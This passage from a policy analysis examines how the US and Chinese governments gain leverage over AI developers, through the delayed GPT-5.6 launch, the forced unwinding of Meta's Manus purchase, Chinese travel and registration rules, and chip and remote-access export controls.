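By Altman's account, the chance that OpenAI would have started with a limited preview was close to zero if officials had shown no concern. That may be a little too low, because he had a reason to blame the government for a delay that annoyed customers, and OpenAI sometimes holds models back on its own initiative. In September, according to Rugaber and colleagues, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. It also said in June that people would spend two more weeks trying to break GPT-5.6's safeguards before the general launch, so it may have welcomed some extra time. A baseline of 5 to 20% allows for this. With the request, the chance was probably 90% or more, so the leverage was roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

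The figure applies to a delay of about two weeks. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step, and Altman told staff he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". An open-ended delay would have cost OpenAI much more, and it might well have refused.

A phone request to Anthropic had failed two weeks earlier, before Commerce issued its export order. The threat of such an order probably influenced OpenAI's answer, but OpenAI also faced an easier demand. Officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw products that customers were already using, while they asked OpenAI to slow a launch that the two sides had been discussing for weeks, since before Anthropic shut its models down. It is therefore unclear from these two cases how much of OpenAI's answer was due to the threat and how much to the easier demand.

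The delay also cost OpenAI little at first. Fable 5, the newest public model from its main rival, Anthropic, was offline until July 1, so customers who wanted the strongest model had fewer alternatives. OpenAI kept waiting for another eight days after Fable 5 returned, even though it was probably losing more sales by then.

| Entry | Episode record: the request to limit GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Demand | Begin with a small group of government-approved partners instead of a general launch. An attempt to stop, in the form of a delay. |
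| Instrument | A request from two White House offices, followed by talks with the Commerce secretary. No legal force, but Commerce had recently issued an export order against Anthropic. |
| What the firm would have done anyway | Probably opened the model to everyone on June 26. It already shared its plans and previews with the government. |
| Response | Full compliance, with public complaints. |
| Speed | OpenAI had agreed by June 25, the day the request became public. |
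| Cost to each side | OpenAI: 13 days without a general release of its best models. Government: criticism that it was running an informal licensing system. |
| Reversal | General release on July 9, after further testing. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the long-term default. |
| Court test | None. Officials issued no order that anyone could challenge. |

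## China: the Manus sale, travel limits and model registration

On April 27, 2026, China's economic planning agency barred Meta from owning Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, and told the parties to undo a sale that had closed four months earlier. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, so the sale was formally between an American company and a Singaporean one, but the two had separated by August. Beijing seldom overrides an AI company's plans so publicly. Much of its influence over Chinese developers comes through a registration process and private instructions, which leave far less evidence.

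### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports without step-by-step supervision. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, is not a frontier developer. It built software that directs Western companies' language models, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). The case therefore shows how far Beijing can control who owns an AI company, but shows little about its power over model training. Meta trains general-purpose models, however, so the order was also a demand on a foreign developer.

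An analysis published by the legal directory Chambers traces Manus's move to Singapore. Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, had a company in Beijing from April 2022, and engineers there reportedly wrote the early version of Manus. A Singapore company followed around 2023. Xiao still owned 28% of the Beijing company at the start of 2025. Manus launched in March 2025, and within about two months the American venture firm Benchmark had led a $75 million investment. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore.

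There is no public sign that any Chinese agency tried to stop the move. Other Chinese technology companies had also relocated to Singapore while keeping working ties with China, a practice nicknamed "Singapore-washing". Beijing objected only after Meta announced the purchase on December 29, 2025. Press reports put the price between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

### The security review

On January 8 the Ministry of Commerce announced that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, cross-border data and mergers. It did not accuse anyone of breaking them. The April decision came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, which is part of the National Development and Reform Commission. The commission and the ministry jointly lead the review system.

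The public text was a single sentence that did not name Meta, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* noted. It cited "laws and regulations" without listing them, so lawyers have had to reconstruct the legal argument. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment inside China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly". The review rules, in force since 2021, apply when a foreign investor gains control of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. The Chambers analysis points out that the decision refers to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a Singapore company. It infers that officials saw one continuous Chinese project that had relocated with the same product and team. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, similarly argues in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that regulators look at where the technology, people and data came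 from.

Before the decision, the consultancy Trivium China had expected Beijing to use its technology export rules instead, by examining the transfer of software from Manus's Chinese companies to its Singapore one (*Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?*). Those rules rely on a published catalogue, and the entry closest to Manus covers speech and interface technology designed for Chinese and minority languages. An agent built on Western models might not have been covered. The investment review uses much broader categories, which may be why officials preferred it.

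The companies also could not appeal the prohibition, because the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final and rules out both administrative reconsideration and lawsuits. Any bargaining has to happen during the review, when the parties may change the deal or offer conditions. A full review can take 105 working days across three stages, or longer in special circumstances. According to the Chambers analysis, the prohibition probably followed a failed negotiation. That is a reasonable inference from the procedure, but nobody has published evidence of such talks.

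### Undoing a finished sale

Meta first said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026). By then Meta had integrated Manus's operations, the law firm O'Melveny reported in *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

By June 11 Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told employees to stop using the product, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In July the Chinese technology group Tencent was negotiating to become the largest shareholder (Dina, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, 2026). Reuters reported that Tencent and two early backers, ZhenFund and HSG, would pay Meta at least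 $2 billion.

On August 11 Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete data that some of them had generated since Meta bought it. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming them. On October 8 Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million.

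The parties undid the sale but could not fully restore the earlier position. Meta's staff still know what they saw of Manus's methods, and outsiders cannot check whether every copy of the shared data has been deleted. Manus's ownership also looks more Chinese than it did before the sale. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as lead investors and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund as participants, but does not name Benchmark, which led the 2025 round. The company now plans to hire in China as well as abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

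### Why the order worked on companies outside China

The formal penalties do not explain Meta's compliance. Zhou mentions "credit-related sanctions" for anyone who ignores a review decision. These are marks against a company in China's official compliance records, and they are much milder than the prison terms for violating the US export order of June. Beijing also could not threaten to close Facebook in China, because it has blocked the site since 2009.

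In late March the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country for the time being. The headline said Manus's leaders "can't leave China", but according to the Chambers analysis the article described guidance, not a formal exit ban. On April 2 the Ministry of Commerce said it was not aware of the matter. If the report is right, the people Meta most needed were within reach of Chinese officials a month before the decision, wherever their company was based.

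Beijing may also have had leverage through Meta's advertising revenue. According to Meta's annual report for 2024, customers in China accounted for about $18 billion of revenue, roughly 11% of the total. These were largely businesses advertising on its platforms to people abroad. If the Chinese government discouraged this advertising, Meta could lose more revenue in a few months than it had paid for Manus. No public evidence shows that officials threatened to do this, but Meta may have been aware of the risk anyway.

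Washington had little reason to help Meta. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* argues that a strong American protest was unlikely because some people in the US national security community also disliked the deal. Buyers were willing to take Manus, so Meta stood to recover much of the price. In Harsanyi's terms, Meta could have lost a lot by refusing and stood to lose fairly little by complying.

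Without Beijing's objection, the chance that Meta would have given up Manus within eight months of buying it was probably below 2%. On the day of the order, a fair estimate of that chance was 80 to 95%, which puts the leverage at roughly 0.8 to 0.9. That figure depends on the founders having homes, relatives or shareholdings in China. If a company's leaders had all settled elsewhere years earlier, they would presumably be harder to reach, and Beijing would have to rely on the buyer's interests alone.

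The effect on other companies may be larger. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes founders cancelling moves abroad and foreign fundraising, which would be anticipatory compliance. Beijing has since given itself clearer powers. The Jerusalem Post reported that new rules let the State Council, China's cabinet, review overseas investments and asset transfers for security risks and order investors to dispose of shares. The official message was softer. In *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, called the decision to block the sale unusual in timing and force, but denied in the headline that Beijing was stopping AI companies from going abroad.

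### Travel limits on AI staff

Reports of limits on other AI workers began before the Manus sale. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The second report is weak evidence of government restrictions, because an employer has its own reasons to stop rivals from recruiting its staff.

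On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that government agencies had begun requiring some senior AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*). Many outlets carried the story, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) is a reprint, and Reuters relayed the report but said it could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

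On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the travel limits had widened, so that spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips. Bloomberg added that this was not a general ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted person's family, according to a summary by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*).

Between the two reports, China published a written rule. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on July 31, and it took effect on September 15. Article 4, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism, lets the Commerce Ministry and other departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving if their violations of export control or technology transfer rules may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits exit bans for visa fraud, or for crimes abroad that harm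 national security, to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for technology cases.

The regulation does not explain the reported travel approvals. Bloomberg's sources described them in May, months before the regulation took effect. Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, also read Article 4 as requiring an actual violation, so officials cannot use it to keep people in the country merely because of their job or employer. The approvals, if they exist, cover people who have not been accused of anything. They might rest on an older law that lets departments bar people from leaving if they may endanger national security, or on no published rule. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that follows export controls, had found no reported use of Article 4 by November 6.

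| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can bar exit after a technology-export violation | Published regulation | Confirmed; no known use by November 6 |
| Officials advised two Manus executives to stay in China | Wall Street Journal | The Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of it |
| Senior staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to travel | Bloomberg, unnamed sources | Reuters could not immediately verify it |
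| Some executives' families need approval too | Bloomberg, unnamed sources | Scope unclear |
| DeepSeek's parent held employees' passports | The Information, unnamed sources | An employer's act; any state role unknown |

The table does not show how much behaviour changed, even if every claim in it is true. Nobody has published the number of trips that officials refused, and a researcher who expects a refusal may never apply. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg also suggested that the policy may push ambitious researchers to emigrate early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. That would reduce Beijing's leverage over the people it wants to keep.

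### Registering a generative AI service

The routine controls are far better documented. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include almost all public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms.

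The company first tests its own model, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial office does its own checks and forwards the file to the national regulator in Beijing. The national regulator publishes the names of the services it accepts, and had registered 302 by the end of 2024. An app that only connects to a registered model goes through a lighter procedure with the local office.

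China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a technical document issued in February 2024. The document lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

| What the company tests (2024 document) | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
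| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

In the last two tests, with 300 questions in each, the model may answer at most 15 that it should refuse and refuse at most 15 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

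The regulator does not publish refusals. A company that falls short can change its model and apply again, and outsiders see only a delayed launch or none. A company that launches without registering risks an order to suspend the service. In June 2025 the regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included unregistered apps, had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. These were mostly small services, so the figure shows that officials act against minor players but not how they treat a company like Alibaba.

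The rules change what leading developers build. DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025, and even copies running outside China tended to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and released the result the next month. DeepSeek had no obvious commercial reason to train the model to avoid these subjects, so Beijing's leverage over political content is probably close to 1. However, complying does developers very little commercial harm, because few customers choose a model for its views on Chinese history.

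### What silence can mean

Beijing often gives instructions orally or in private, and a company that objects has strong reasons not to mention it. Suppose officials privately make 50 unwelcome demands of a developer in one year, and it obeys them all. Now suppose they make only two, both for things the developer already planned to do. The public record would show no refusals or disputes in either case, though leverage would be near 1 in the first and zero in the second. Reported advice on which chips to buy is hard to interpret for the same reason, as are any instructions passed through state shareholders or Communist Party committees inside companies.

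The Manus case became public because foreigners were involved. Meta had to respond to reporters, and Manus had to explain to users why their data would disappear. A similar order to a company with only Chinese owners and customers might never have become public, so the known cases are a poor sample of what Beijing asks for. State media commentary does not make up for this, since it shows what officials want companies to believe about a decision, which may not be the reason for it.

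Some evidence suggests limits on Beijing's control, or at least on its demands. The draft of the 2023 rules would have made developers guarantee that training data was true and accurate, and retrain a model within three months of finding prohibited output. After companies and academics objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve the data, dropped the deadline and exempted research and services that are not open to the public. Beijing also made concessions over TikTok, whose Chinese parent, ByteDance, develops AI. Beijing had used its technology-export rules to block a forced sale of the app's American business, but in January 2026 a joint venture with majority American ownership took over that business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The settlement came amid wider trade bargaining, so ByteDance's own wishes may have had little influence on it.

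On September 23 Gizmodo reported that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI developers, on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Claude. If the suspicion is correct, registration did not stop them from sending users' data to an American company.

Open-weight models are harder to interpret as evidence of Beijing's leverage. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish them while Beijing reportedly restricts the travel of the people who make them. Officials are unlikely to have tried and failed to stop the releases, given how easily they stopped the Manus sale. They probably think that worldwide use of Chinese models matters more than secrecy, and that the knowledge to guard is in the researchers' heads. If so, both the government and the developers want publication, and the releases are not evidence of who would prevail if they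 disagreed.

Better evidence may come from Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must tell investors about material regulatory problems. For now, the evidence suggests that Beijing has great power to stop a Chinese-founded company from selling itself to an American one, and to shape political content. Its power to make leading Chinese laboratories build or hand over something is much harder to estimate, because there is no documented case of one resisting such an order.

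| Entry | Episode record: China and the Manus sale |
|---|---|
| Demand | Undo Meta's completed purchase and restore the earlier position. An attempt to stop a sale, which in effect compelled Meta to hand back a business. |
| Instrument | A security review decision by an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, after a public assessment by the Commerce Ministry. Officials had reportedly advised two executives not to leave China. |
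| What the firm would have done anyway | Meta would almost certainly have kept Manus, which it had already integrated. |
| Response | Full compliance, after Meta first defended the deal as lawful. |
| Speed | Meta had cut off Manus's access to its data systems by June 11, about six weeks after the order. Manus announced its return to independence on August 11, after three and a half months. |
| Cost to each side | Meta: the product, its team and months of integration work. Manus: its buyer and some users' data, offset by more than $500 million of new funding. Beijing: more reason for founders to leave early and for foreign investors to stay away. |
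| Reversal | None by Beijing. |
| Court test | None. Chinese law makes the decision final. |

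## Chips and data centres as a means of pressure

Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and very few companies can supply them. A government that controls those companies, or the sites where the chips run, can therefore pressure a developer without addressing it directly. In 2026 Chinese developers faced this pressure from two governments. Beijing limited how many American chips they could import, and on November 19 Washington began requiring licences for American chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

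### Why a government can cut off compute

Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a Japanese bank. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips with American equipment and software, and the United States claims authority under its export law over products made that way. Washington can therefore control chips that never pass through the United States.

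Data centres are also easy to find. The largest can hold more than 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and their buildings and power lines show up on satellite images. A company cannot move one quickly or in secret.

Cutting off a company's supply of new chips may do little harm in the first month but a great deal by the second year, because the company keeps the chips it has while its rivals soon buy better ones. Nvidia's H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until Nvidia introduced Blackwell in late 2024, and Nvidia planned to release a still more powerful line, Rubin, in the second half of 2026.

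A government could stop OpenAI's or Anthropic's work within hours by ordering their cloud providers to cut them off. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from a research group that tracks AI development, finds that both developers own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own large data centres, so a government would have to order them to switch off their own machines.

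### Where the chips are and who owns them

Estimates of each country's share of compute differ because they measure different things. Some count chips by location, others by owner.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segal, for May 2025 | Performance of chip clusters, by country | United States 75%, China 15% | Companies do not disclose every cluster |
| MUFG, February 2026 | Frontier compute, by country | United States 75%, China 15%, EU under 5%, others 5% | A bank's chart, which cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve but gives no method |
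| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, October 2026 | Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | Smugglers file false customs records or none |
| Epoch AI, for the end of 2025 | Chips that five US companies own | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: 71% | Does not show where the chips are |

The October estimate is the most useful for working out where the chips are, because Epoch AI built it from customs records and included the chips China makes itself. MUFG's and Segal's figures shouldn't count as independent estimates, because they match so closely that they probably come from the same data.

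To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI works out how many each maker sold, mainly from the makers' reported revenue, and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it and leaves out smuggled chips. The five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Many of their data centres are abroad, but a US order to the parent company can reach those too, so Washington has leverage over more than the 72% of compute located in the United States.

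### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

China's regulators began discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips in the summer of 2025. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet US export limits. Nvidia denied that the H20 contained a back door. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

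After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper reported that DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on the Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). The newspaper's sources said the training problems were the main reason the new model missed its planned May launch. DeepSeek has not confirmed the account.

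If the report is accurate, the government had enough influence to get DeepSeek to try training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek could not make them work. It lost months on the attempt, and a company less willing to please officials might have given up sooner. Huawei had already trained large models of its own on Ascend chips, so the engineers who knew the hardware best could do it.

The clearest evidence of Beijing's leverage comes from Nvidia's H200 chip, because Washington had largely stopped blocking its sale to China. President Trump agreed to allow the sales in December 2025, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy on January 15 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Reuters reported at the end of December that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026.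 Yet in May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the chip had still produced no revenue in China and that the company did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

Beijing relented in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, but each had to specify how many it needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000. Officials had worried about cybersecurity and the effect on China's own chip industry, but demand for compute had become too strong. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cited analysts who thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training capacity temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency.

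ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200 chips in August, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). The US government was thought to have licensed up to 100,000 for each company, so each had about a tenth of its allowance in mainland China. Most of the allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

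If Beijing had not objected, there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that ByteDance or Alibaba would still have had no H200s on the mainland by the end of May, mostly because US licensing was also slow. Almost none arrived, so Beijing's leverage over these purchases was roughly 0.8. It had much less effect on the companies' total compute, because they could rent the same or better chips in Malaysia or Thailand. Beijing's objection therefore pushed part of China's AI industry into countries where Washington could put pressure on it.

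### Washington's rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US rules controlled where a chip went but did not stop a Chinese company from using it over the internet. In May, Washington tightened its position on chips bought by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said this was more a clarification than a new restriction. Chinese companies could still legally rent chips by the hour from foreign data centres, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

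The new rule closed that route. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and had directed the bureau to issue it, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the terms:

- Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
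- Compute is significant above 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed that US export rules use. Data centres that share their workloads over a network count as one.
- The rule covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers cannot simply rent them to a Chinese company.
- Data centres already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
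- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the user has a US headquarters or parent.

The threshold of 12 million points is low. An H200 scores about 15,800 points, so a Malaysian data centre would exceed the threshold by renting about 760 of them to one Chinese developer. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of chips at some sites, and far too few to train a frontier model on a normal schedule.

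The rule puts pressure on data centre operators and imposes no duty on the Chinese developers. Operators need Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business, so the rule's warning about future exports gives them a reason to drop Chinese customers. BIS also made claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. Operators that fear prosecution for old contracts have another reason to drop those customers.

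Before the rule existed, Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, as Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 7 in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Nvidia appears to have been complying in advance, since Washington was already considering curbs and the company would otherwise have had little reason to turn away customers.

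Reports of the early effects on developers rely on anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. In an example with invented numbers, a developer spends three months preparing each model and then needs 90,000 chip-months to train it. With 30,000 chips, training takes three months and a new model appears every six months. With 10,000 chips, training takes nine months and the gap doubles to twelve months.

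Moonshot's figure is a forecast, and it applies only to a complete cut-off, which operators with fewer than 760 H200s for Chinese customers could avoid. A company in its position might also exaggerate the damage to win a softer rule. The first test will come in 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its usual schedule would bring the next major model in January, before the 90 days run out. A long delay to the model after that would be better evidence of damage.

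Even then, the rule might be only partly responsible. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation at American companies. The new chip restrictions could delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Overseas operators reacted within days. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The drop is consistent with a loss of Chinese customers but could have other causes.

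Beijing threatened countermeasures on November 17 and asked for talks. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but they did not resolve the dispute over AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A trade truce between the countries expires in January, so Washington may still give up the rule in a deal, as it did with the H200 ban.

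### Smuggling, Huawei and cheaper training

Smugglers have evaded chip controls from the start. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an earlier chip about as fast as the H200. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute and more than three times the number of H200s that Beijing was expected to approve. Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

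Some Chinese developers may rent banned chips in China. Bloomberg saw documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips there, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, a very small cluster. Moonshot was also reportedly seeking capacity from European cloud firms, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, published ten days before BIS filed its rule. Those firms now face the same 12-million-point limit as any other operator.

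Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This is due more to the pause in Nvidia's official exports than to Huawei's strength. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Domestic chips somewhat reduce Washington's leverage over Chinese developers, but for several years they will not replace the chips those companies can rent or smuggle.

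Developers can also make do with fewer chips. On November 23 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it says is built on a model with 750 billion parameters and matches models with two to three trillion. In the hypothetical example above, a method that halved the training work would cut the developer's release gap from twelve months to seven and a half. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, also saves compute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic models on the output of American ones. This use of American models gives Washington a second way to apply pressure, because American developers control who can use them.

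Four years of chip controls did not stop Moonshot from building Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that British and American government testers tried K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The controls may have held K3 back, but nobody can observe how good it would have been with unlimited chips. The best estimate is that the controls delay Chinese developers by months, and that the November rule could add several more if overseas operators obey it.

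### Whether an American developer could leave

A company unhappy with its government might move abroad, as Manus moved from China to Singapore. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily prevent an American developer from leaving.

To escape US control, a frontier developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and models abroad. Shipping the chips counts as an export, so the president could refuse permission under the Export Administration Regulations without asking Congress. He could also declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions involving foreign interests, to block the company's transfers of money and property. Smuggling the chips out would be difficult, because the company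 would have to move millions and smugglers move a few thousand at a time. Banks, shipping firms and cloud companies that helped the company would also risk prosecution.

A company could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but it would need new chips. Officials could press manufacturers not to sell to it by threatening their access to American equipment. Redwood Research concludes that companies cannot gain leverage by threatening to leave, unless one is so far ahead that it can accept a delay of years.

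The argument about chips is strong, and the November rule made it stronger. American companies can receive advanced chips in Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, a privilege that a developer would lose by moving its headquarters to a third country. The argument about models is incomplete, because the same rule formally removed model parameters from the export control list, after the bureau had stopped enforcing that entry in 2025. A developer can therefore take a model abroad without a licence unless the government imposes a licence requirement. The June order against Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department can do this by letter in an afternoon, though no court has ruled on that method.

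The emergency act is a less certain legal basis than the essay suggests. It covers only property in which a foreigner has some interest, and it bars the president from restricting the export of "informational materials". Two federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked parts of Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, and a developer could argue that a model's parameters qualify. A recent ruling against Trump's tariffs under the same act could also weaken the case, though Redwood Research argues that it doesn't apply because the tariffs were taxes, not prohibitions.

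The largest gap in US controls is that people can leave. The United States does not require its AI researchers to get permission to travel, and according to the essay, individuals could take their private savings with them. A few hundred engineers could resign and join a new company in Paris without breaking export rules by moving, although sharing controlled technology there might break them. They would start without chips or a model, but in a field where methods change every few months, their experience might be worth more than the parameters of last year's model.

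The essay also shows less about leverage than its title suggests. A developer that cannot leave can still refuse a demand, go to court or withhold a product, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon without leaving California. Preventing a developer from leaving matters most when it would rather emigrate than accept a government's demand, and so far no demand on an American developer has come close to being that unacceptable.

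### European and British dependence

European and British developers depend on American chips much as Chinese ones do, but under less restrictive rules. Mistral, the leading French developer, announced in 2025 that it would install 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a site south of Paris. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The largest American sites hold more than 20 times as many chips as Mistral planned to install.

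Mistral is better protected than a company that rents computing power, because an order to Amazon or Microsoft would not shut down its own data centre. It still needs Nvidia for replacement chips. British start-ups that rent from American cloud companies could lose their computing power on the day of such an order. Google DeepMind, in London, presumably uses its parent company's chips and data centres, so the British government could do little to replace them if Google moved DeepMind's work elsewhere.

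The US government has considered limiting chip sales to some European countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let 18 allies, including Britain, France and Germany, buy freely while capping sales to other countries, including Poland. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before it restricted anyone. Nobody has reported a case in which the US government threatened to restrict a European developer's access to chips to change its conduct.

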